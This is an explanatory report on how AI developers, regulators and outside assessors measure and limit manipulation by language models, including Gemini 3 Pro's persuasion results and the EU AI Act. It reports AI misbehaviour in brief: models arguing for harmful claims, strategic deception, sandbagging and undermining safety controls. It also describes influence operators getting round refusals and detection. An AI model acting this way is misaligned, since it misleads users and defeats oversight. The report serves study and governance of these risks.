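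The second test measured efficacy, using an early version of the experiment that Akbulut and colleagues later ran in three countries. Of 610 British participants, 421 talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, and 189 read cards with arguments. On most measures, both Gemini models changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the cards did, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google wrote that it saw no evidence that the extra manipulative cues made the new model better at manipulating people, and that the results did not come near the alert threshold.

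Kowal and colleagues interpret the same results differently in an analysis published by the research organisation FAR.AI. They point out that the average odds of a belief change roughly doubled from the old model to the new one. The error bars on some measures cover almost the whole chart, so the study had too few participants to show whether the increase was real. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro is both more willing to persuade and better at it.

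The odds of changing someone's mind can double from one model to the next without the difference being statistically significant. Suppose, as an invented example, that 15 of 50 people change sides after talking to the old model and 23 of 50 do so after talking to the new one. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.85, an odds ratio of about 2. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.5, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a more than fourfold increase. With 100 people per model and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 1.1 to 3.5, and the difference would be significant.

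Google's statement that it found no significant difference is accurate, but a reader could take it to mean that the models are equally persuasive, which the study doesn't show. Kowal and colleagues can reasonably treat the doubled average as the best available guess, but it is a weak one because it rests on the two measures of belief, and results this noisy can produce a large average by chance. The larger study by Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro without comparing it with the older model, so it can't show which is more persuasive either.

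The decision to release Gemini 3 Pro depended less on this comparison than on how far the model's results were from the alert threshold, which the report doesn't give. Readers can't tell whether an odds ratio of 3 would have been close to the threshold, or whether Google compared the threshold with the average result or with the top of the confidence interval. That choice could matter a great deal because the interval is so wide. Google does say that it allows a safety margin for uncertainty, and that if it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though the model had.

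The rise in manipulative cues had little effect on the decision. The critical level concerns what a malicious user could achieve with the model, so Google relies mainly on the efficacy test to judge whether a model is near it. A model that manipulated twice as often, but no more successfully, would be no closer to the threshold. Google promised to keep monitoring the rise and to look for more ways to reduce it. The company used the taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues to model the risk, but based the threshold on outcome harm rather than process harm because its framework deals with dangerous capabilities.

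Outside testers also examined the model before its release. In one evaluation, they sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and damage to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful replies. In FAR.AI's own test, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro argued for almost every plainly harmful statement. The two results are compatible if most of the 75,000 prompts didn't directly instruct the model to persuade someone.

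Other outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare cases, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at hiding what it did or understanding its own situation. That argument will weaken as models improve at both, even if their tendency to deceive stays the same.

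### Anthropic, Meta, xAI and OpenAI's second framework

Other large developers have been closer to OpenAI's position than to Google's. Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but said it didn't yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. It has since tested models for manipulation, including in the simulated influence campaign described in the previous section. Meta's February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* set thresholds only for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons.

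xAI, which makes the Grok models, set no threshold for persuasion in its August 2025 framework but did set one for lying. It required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK, which puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe to be true. A limit that permits a model to lie in nearly half of such cases is unlikely to hold back many releases.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The document covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Its bar for severe harm is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's and includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

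For manipulation, though, the document contains little that could hold up a release. For each of the other three dangers, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be. It describes no tiers for manipulation and says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess it. It believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

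Monitoring suits influence campaigns, which often show up only across many accounts. It suits the savings chatbot less well, because each customer has a separate, polite conversation and the harm may not be evident until someone needs the money back.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release. The announcement deals with hacking, monitoring and models that misbehave without being told to, but doesn't mention persuasion.

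### What EU law requires

The four dangers in OpenAI's newer document are the same four that the EU singles out in its code of practice for large AI models. European law bans certain manipulative uses of AI outright and requires the developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of manipulation.

The ban is in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. It applies to an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

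- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

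A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is likely.

The last condition excludes a lot of manipulation. If an online shop's assistant lies about its cheaper kettle and the customer overpays by £35, the lie is deliberate and changes the decision, but few lawyers would call the harm significant. The steering of book buyers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues would probably fall outside the ban too, since most of the steered buyers were about as happy with their choice as anyone else. The savings chatbot could fall under the ban if it frightened a customer into locking away money she needed for rent. EU consumer law, which forbids misleading and aggressive sales practices, covers more everyday cases.

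The third condition is also difficult to prove, because it depends on what someone would have done without the manipulation. An experiment with a control group can show that a chatbot raised purchases by 20 percentage points, but not which buyers would have bought anyway. It is also unclear whether "purposefully" covers a manipulative habit that a model picked up in training without anyone intending it.

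The AI Act's rules on powerful models apply before anyone has been harmed. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign it must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which it describes as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

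Signatories to the code promise to define measurable risk tiers, to release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, and to explain that judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's decision to set no tiers for manipulation fits poorly with these promises. Google's critical capability level fits the code better, although it too is exploratory. Both companies choose their own thresholds and tests.

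These rules were in force in December 2026:

| Rule | Applies since | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025, with fines since August 2025 | Anyone who sells or uses such an AI system in the EU |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models; those already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
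| Code of practice | Published July 2025 | Companies that choose to sign |

A company that breaches the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for breaching the duties on powerful models is €15 million or 3%.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show the Commission by other means that it meets the same legal duties. The Commission can demand information from a developer, test a model itself and, if necessary, order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. This gives a European regulator some control over release decisions, which company frameworks leave to the company, though the regulator would first have to establish what level of manipulation is unacceptable.

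## Who checks the developers' own findings?

Google chose its own threshold for harmful manipulation, ran its own persuasion experiment on Gemini 3 Pro and decided which results to publish. Other developers do much the same, so anyone who doubts their conclusions needs another way to check them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work in their offices, but most of these assessors study dangers other than manipulation.

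### Auditing the company, the model and the product

Suppose a developer says its model rarely manipulates anyone, and a bank uses that model for its savings chatbot. An auditor could examine the developer's procedures, the model or the finished chatbot, and would need different evidence for each.

To audit the **procedures**, an auditor checks whether the developer's tests support its conclusions. The auditor needs the test protocols, any thresholds set in advance, and raw data such as transcripts and each participant's answers. With these, an auditor could see how close Gemini 3 Pro came to Google's alert threshold, which the published report doesn't include.

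OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an audit in which outsiders reviewed the company's experiments instead of repeating them. The experiments, done before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, estimated how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to the review and gave reasons for the suggestions it rejected. The same approach would suit persuasion experiments, which are expensive to repeat with thousands of people.

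To audit a model, the auditor needs it both with its safeguards, to measure how often it declines to manipulate, and without them, to measure how persuasive it would be if someone got past them. OpenAI has given testers both versions for tests on biology and hacking. It also let some testers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

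The **product** includes everything built around the model, such as the bank's system prompt. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face argued that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the surrounding software (quoted in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The auditor would need the prompt and a sample of real conversations. To protect customers, the bank could remove identifying details from the conversations, or run the auditor's classifier on its own computers and release only the totals. If the bank holds the logs, the developer may be unable to arrange any of this.

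### Outside researchers and government institutes

Researchers with ordinary public access don't need the developer's permission to publish, so FAR.AI could report that Gemini 3 Pro argued for almost every plainly harmful statement in its tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement. But these researchers usually have to wait until a model is released, and they can't see the developer's unpublished tests or its users' conversations.

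Testers invited by a company before release see more but give up some freedom to publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require testers to get its written approval before publishing anything. The contract terms and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. The definition of an unreleased model includes individual versions, so if a tester found that an early version lied to customers and OpenAI then released a different one, the original transcripts would still be confidential.

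Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for their income. According to Eastern Eye, the UK's AISI is one of the few independent bodies that can test some of the most powerful models before release. AISI lists human influence, including manipulation, among its main areas of work. In three experiments with over 76,000 participants, it tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues to find out how factors such as model size and personalised arguments affect persuasiveness. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, a benchmark that checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask.

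AISI has also studied longer-term chatbot use. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI's Gausen (2025) reports that participants increasingly sought AI companionship while enjoying it less. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots created the strongest attachment. A test of single replies would miss these effects. Gausen considers randomised trials the gold standard because an argument's effect depends on who reads it and what they already believe.

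AISI can do much of this research without a special agreement, by paying people to talk to models that are already on sale, but testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation. AISI has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on joint research, and OpenAI names AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, as partners. Such memoranda usually aren't legally binding, and the public summaries include no requirement that either company submit its models for manipulation tests.

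### Assessors inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that a team of six from METR would get "employee-like access". The team has company equipment, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

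OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements at the two companies.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Severe risks, such as AI speeding up its own development | Whether models undermine their developer's controls | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and other faults |
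| The company may redact | Sensitive information in categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| The assessor may reveal | Whether findings depended on redacted material | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether redactions affected its conclusions |
| Other limits | Anthropic decides what fits the categories | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |

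Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it controls what is redacted from them. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers know what METR concluded and that evidence is missing, but they can't fully check the reasoning.

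An audit of manipulation might need fewer redactions, because a transcript in which a chatbot frightens a customer into buying a bond reveals little that competitors could use. Some redactions would still be reasonable, since a detailed account of which prompts made the model most persuasive could help a fraudster.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as one of seven principles for outside assessment. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify if a chatbot is misleading customers, who could protect themselves if they knew.

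### Do any of these assessments cover manipulation of users?

None of the arrangements clearly checks the developers' own findings. The closest is Transluce's pilot with OpenAI, which was due to start in early December 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff would review selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs to learn how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

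The announcement doesn't say whom the model might be manipulating, and doesn't mention experiments with people or conversations with real customers. Transluce could find that OpenAI's tests are good at detecting appeals to guilt without learning whether those appeals change anyone's mind. The review could still be useful, because a developer that measures manipulation badly may not know it has a problem.

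The other assessors at OpenAI study different subjects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for the other two, METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and will then probably test the company's monitoring systems. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Any of the three could find a model manipulating someone, but none is assigned to measure how often models manipulate users.

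Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic could include testing for manipulation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists red-teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests. These categories are broad enough to include checking whether an AI sales assistant is dishonest, but the document doesn't commit Accenture to doing so.

### What outsiders can add

Outside assessors sometimes disagree with the developer in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact this review too, but the published version still included the disagreement. That disagreement concerned automated AI research, but assessors could similarly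 dispute whether a model had reached a threshold for manipulation.

Assessors who work inside the company can also examine the model during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Manipulative habits can also start in training. If a savings chatbot flatters people, an assessor who can see which replies the training rewarded might discover that raters preferred flattery, while an assessor with only the finished model would have to guess the cause.

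Talking to staff can help for similar reasons. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. For example, an engineer might mention that a new version keeps people chatting longer and that nobody has checked why.

### Selective access, missing standards and dependence

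Von Arx complains that OpenAI allows too little of this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. According to Von Arx, only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If someone who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule might well deter an employee from reporting that managers had ignored a manipulation problem.

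OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce acknowledges that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know about any refusals, though they still won't have the missing evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as credible and voluntary but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

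Both companies also say no standards exist yet for embedded assessment. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which could make different assessors' independence easier to compare. Their findings would still be hard to compare if they used inconsistent methods, as Solaiman warned. Manipulation is a clear example, since Dementaviciute and colleagues found that published persuasion tests rank models very differently. An auditor could follow every access rule and still get a reassuring result by choosing an easy test.

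The hardest problem to solve is that assessors depend on the company's consent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have social ties to people at AI companies (which METR itself disclosed), and Anthropic can revoke its access. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't simply send its examiners away. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, written well before these arrangements, METR explained that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

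Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but METR can still put pressure on the company by publishing an unwelcome conclusion, and ending its access afterwards would embarrass Anthropic. That pressure is weaker if only evidence that Anthropic never shared would reveal the problem. The European Commission can demand information under the AI Act, although it would still need staff who know how to test for manipulation.

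Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, and Transluce takes none for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and its funders include AISI. Anthropic does pay Accenture, which also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The company aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

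### A minimal audit of manipulation

No published standard sets out what an audit of manipulation must include. Existing assessments and experiments suggest at least these parts:

1. **A claim to check.** The developer states in writing what it believes about the model, such as "it doesn't lie to customers when an operator asks it to", and which result would prove it wrong. It does this before the auditor starts testing.
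2. **Both versions of the model.** The auditor tests it with and without safeguards and reports refusals separately from failed attempts. People check a sample of the LLM judge's labels, including borderline cases.
3. **An experiment with people.** Participants talk to the model or join a control group at random. The auditor measures what they do as well as what they believe, with enough participants to detect an effect that matters.
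4. **The product in use.** The auditor reads the real system prompt and a privacy-protected sample of conversations, chosen by the auditor rather than the company.
5. **A report with its gaps marked.** It lists the access that the auditor requested and didn't get, and explains how redactions affect the conclusions. Someone with the power to act receives the full version. In Transluce's case, that is the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

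Outside researchers can already run the experiment in the third part on any commercially available model. For the savings chatbot, the fourth part requires the bank's consent as well as the developer's, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with assessors cannot provide the bank's consent.

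## What persuasive content do developers forbid, and how do they enforce it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules that an auditor could check a model or product against. A usage policy tells customers what they may do with the company's models. Conduct rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and what Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, describe how the model should behave. If a bank tells its savings chatbot to lie about a bond's withdrawal penalty, the bank breaks the usage policy, and the chatbot breaks the conduct rules if it obeys.

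### Rules for customers

All three companies ban fraud, deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about elections. They differ on manipulation that involves no false statements, and on ordinary political campaigning.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans products that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. That wording is close to the EU's ban but doesn't require significant harm, so it could cover the shop assistant that lies about a cheaper kettle. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers scams and "other deceptive actions" but has no specific rule against manipulation. If the savings chatbot made a customer feel guilty until she bought the bond, without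 saying anything false, the bank would break OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules but probably not Google's.

Anthropic has two further rules that affect the bank. A chatbot for consumers must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. A qualified person must also review any personal recommendation to buy an investment product before the customer receives it. If the bond counts as an investment product, a chatbot that recommends it without this review breaks the policy, even if the recommendation is honest.

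OpenAI's policy bans political campaigning and lobbying, but the company's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* limits the campaigning ban to "scaled campaign messaging". A candidate can get help with a speech she will deliver herself, but she can't use OpenAI's models to produce campaign emails or run a chatbot that talks to voters. She also can't use them to adapt a message for different groups of voters, even if a person checks every version. The ban applies to all users, not only official campaigns, and OpenAI says it is meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

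An earlier Anthropic policy prohibited promoting any candidate, party, issue or position. In 2025, Anthropic replaced this blanket ban with narrower rules after users reported that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The current election rules cover deception, intimidation and disruption, and don't mention honest messages aimed at particular voters. Google has no general ban on campaigning.

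| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-sided speech for a candidate to deliver | Allowed | Allowed if not misleading | No specific rule |
| Honest campaign emails to 10,000 voters | Forbidden | Allowed if they don't hide the sponsor or the use of AI | No specific rule |
| Posts by invented voters | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden as deception |
| A sales chatbot that manipulates with true statements | Forbidden | Forbidden | No specific rule |

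### Rules for the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's own adjustable instructions come next, followed by the operator's, the user's, and finally defaults that the context can change.

The ban on political manipulation is a root rule and covers content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". The model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the audience is the general public, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

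In a harder example from OpenAI, a man gives his age, mentions his two young daughters and asks the model to argue him out of his choice of candidate. He has consented to persuasion, like the smoker who asks a chatbot to frighten him into quitting. OpenAI wants the model to give him relevant information and the general case for the other candidate, but not to build an argument around his circumstances. Otherwise, anyone could get a tailored argument by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. OpenAI also counts a flat refusal as a violation, because the man has a legitimate reason to ask.

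Another rule forbids the model from steering users towards "an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. The savings chatbot would be serving the bank's agenda, though, not its own, and OpenAI gives operators broad latitude. If an operator's instruction conflicts with a user's request, the model must not quietly follow it in a way that misleads the user, unless the operator has marked the instruction as confidential. Even then, the model should normally decline to answer rather than lie. The bank could probably make the chatbot promote the bond and refuse to discuss its instructions, but it probably couldn't make the chatbot deny that the penalty exists.

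According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude's constitution calls for treating different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. Anthropic tests this with prompts from across the political spectrum, and a model scores badly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. But the test measures balance, so a model that wrote equally manipulative essays for both sides might still score well.

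Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against these rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. These scores may be too high, because each company's model judged its own replies and could miss its own mistakes.

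The public doesn't fully agree with OpenAI's rules. When the company had people compare replies, their preferences matched rankings based on its Model Spec about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### Five layers of enforcement

Developers typically train a model to refuse by giving it harmful requests along with harmless ones that look similar, and rewarding it for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the others. Anthropic checks the result with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, the figures fell to 94% and 90%.

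The fall is not surprising, because a request for false voting dates is easy to recognise, while an influence operation consists largely of routine writing tasks. The model also receives only the conversation, and a request for 50 short posts about electricity prices doesn't show whether they will be posted under the names of 50 fake voters.

Anthropic includes instructions on political neutrality in the system prompt for every conversation in its own app, Claude.ai. Before an election, a developer can add other instructions, such as to use only accurate claims, but only in its own products.

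Developers can use a classifier to screen the user's message before the model answers, and the answer before the user sees it. The classifier is separate from the model, so a user who persuades the model to write something forbidden still has to get past the filter. But the classifier evaluates only the text, and a scam can use the same words as a genuine charity appeal and differ only in where the money goes.

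OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes an alternative to blocking, in which requests for pictures of election interference produce cartoon-like illustrations. People can still make political satire, but the images are harder to mistake for photographic evidence.

**Account monitoring.** By monitoring accounts, developers can connect conversations that look harmless on their own. Google combines automated detection with human review, notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict accounts after repeated ones, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Anthropic can warn users, slow their access or close their accounts. OpenAI and Google let users appeal.

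Banned users can open new accounts. Developers also can't track the material their models produce once someone copies it elsewhere, so they need help from social media companies or outside researchers to find out what happened to it.

Labels are meant to help people recognise AI content after it leaves the developer's product. OpenAI adds two to its images. The first is SynthID, an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot. The second, which follows the C2PA standard, is signed information about the image's origin attached to the file. It can hold more detail than a watermark. OpenAI is also previewing a public tool that checks for both.

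A label identifies where an image came from, not whether it is misleading. A watermark may appear on a candidate's honest poster and be missing from a fake photograph made with another company's model. These labels also don't cover text, which most of the persuasion experiments used.

### Why an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms

Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are manipulative, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 950 true alerts and 9,990 false ones. The filter would classify about 99% of all conversations correctly, but only about 9% of its alerts would be right. If the company closed an account after every alert, it would penalize users for about ten innocent conversations for each manipulative one.

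This is called the base-rate problem because it arises when manipulation is rare in the traffic. It doesn't show up in a test with equal numbers of harmful and legitimate requests. With 300 of each, the same filter would raise about 285 true alerts and only three false ones.

Developers can improve these numbers in several ways. The table shows three of these methods applied to the same million conversations, with invented but plausible error rates.

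| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Second check of flagged conversations | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| Accounts with at least three flags | 50 accounts | 50 accounts | 50% |
| Filter for one narrow category | 285 | 100 | 74% |

**Staged review** runs a fast filter on every conversation and a slower, more thorough model on whatever the filter flags. The second row shows the result if this model confirms 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. People then read 1,355 conversations instead of 10,940, which takes 68 hours instead of 547 at three minutes each. But the second model also dismisses 95 manipulative conversations that the filter had caught. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because both models could wrongly flag the same text for the same reason, such as a novelist's speech for a fictional cult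 leader.

Counting flags by account helps because manipulators tend to repeat themselves. Suppose 50,000 accounts hold 20 conversations each, and all 1,000 manipulative conversations come from 50 of them. An innocent user has about a one in 1,000 chance of triggering three or more false alarms in 20 conversations. A reviewer who examines only accounts with at least three flags would find nearly all 50 manipulators and about 50 innocent people. This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, but a teacher who runs a course on propaganda could trigger one every week. A manipulator can also stay below the threshold by using many accounts.

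**A narrower category** is easier for the filter to detect. "A batch of posts that the user wants to pass off as the views of unconnected people" is much more specific than "manipulation". The last row assumes that 300 of the 1,000 manipulative conversations fit this category, and that the filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 10,000. Most of its alerts are correct, but it misses 715 manipulative conversations.

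The right balance also depends on what happens after an alert. If the filter is wrong, adding a note of caution to a reply does little harm, but closing an account can do a lot of harm. Anthropic tells users that a blocked output doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules.

### Influence operations that developers have disrupted

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic rated their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One content stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Most ratings were Two or Three, and most of the content got little or no response from real people.

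One operation, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on around 70 invented news sites. More than 250 fake accounts commented on them. The agency sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Anthropic saw little sign that real readers engaged with most of the content and put the operation in Category Two.

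A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four. Its staff used Claude to prepare scripts and posts, and a local radio station broadcast the content every day. Across the nine cases, the widest genuine reach came through state media, which already had an audience. This supports Simon's argument that getting attention is harder than being persuasive.

But low reach doesn't prove that AI-written propaganda is harmless. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so the ratings partly reflect its enforcement. Anthropic can also only report the operations it found, and the ones it missed may have been better hidden.

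The Breakout Scale also measures how far content spreads rather than whether anyone believes it. In one Category Two case, people linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. Claude then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. A private conversation with someone you trust may change your mind more than an article on an unknown website, even though it reaches only one person.

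The cases also show how the layers of enforcement work together. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the operation in the Central African Republic, but the user switched to anonymous sources and carried on. Anthropic closed the account after a tip from a research group. In Kenya, someone had Claude write political posts in batches of 50 and made them look like spontaneous public opinion. The same person advertised shops this way, so the individual requests may have looked like ordinary marketing. Anthropic began investigating after OpenAI reported similar activity on its own platform.

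After such investigations, Anthropic builds detectors for the operators' habits, such as using a fixed format for every batch. Like the other narrow filters described above, these detectors should produce few false alarms, but they work only until the operators change their habits. An operator in Bangladesh, whose software requested fabricated news in fixed batches, had already used 29 accounts to avoid detection, and Anthropic expects further attempts.

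OpenAI's cases suggest that internal reports on a campaign can be as revealing as the propaganda. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which gave OpenAI evidence of their scale. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes the company's ban on accounts, probably from China, that produced comments and cartoons criticising US trade and technology policy. Those users also had ChatGPT edit their work reports. A classifier that looks only for propaganda would probably miss such reports, but an investigator who reads the whole account can see what work they describe.

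### Uneven safeguards against conspiracy theories

Influence operations involve users who want to deceive others, but a chatbot can also mislead a user who is merely curious. In late 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues tested this for *Just Asking Questions* (2026) by asking seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories. They asked 5 to 15 questions about each theory, some neutral and some that assumed the theory was true.

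The chatbots usually gave factual answers to questions about the 9/11 attacks, Barack Obama's birthplace and the supposed spraying of chemicals from aircraft. They most openly criticized racist theories, such as the claim that someone is deliberately replacing white populations. They were much less critical of conspiracy theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, often presenting them alongside the official account and encouraging users to investigate further. They gave weaker answers on recent claims, such as the theory that Donald Trump staged an assassination attempt.

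Perplexity most consistently corrected false claims and directed users to reliable sources. Grok's "Fun Mode", which xAI designed to be edgy, often treated the theories as open questions and directed users to websites that promoted them. The phrasing of the question mattered less than the choice of chatbot. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of replies to leading questions and 73% of replies to neutral ones.

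FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that companies design their safeguards selectively, paying particular attention to racism and national traumas. They suspect that avoiding a public scandal is part of the motive. The differences between topics are clear, but the explanation is less certain because the researchers saw only the replies. Models are trained on decades of speculation about the Kennedy assassination, and the researchers acknowledge that some questions about it remain open. A model could therefore give a noncommittal reply even if its safeguards had no gap. The researchers who labelled the replies also had low agreement about which ones expressed disapproval, and part of the argument about racism depends on that label.

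The chatbots in the study are now old, but the APE results from March 2026 also varied widely between topics. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend training chatbots to recognise conspiratorial ways of asking questions instead of maintaining a list of forbidden theories. That could help with rumours that are only a few days old, but it would be harder because people also ask leading questions about real scandals.

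### The cost of refusing too much

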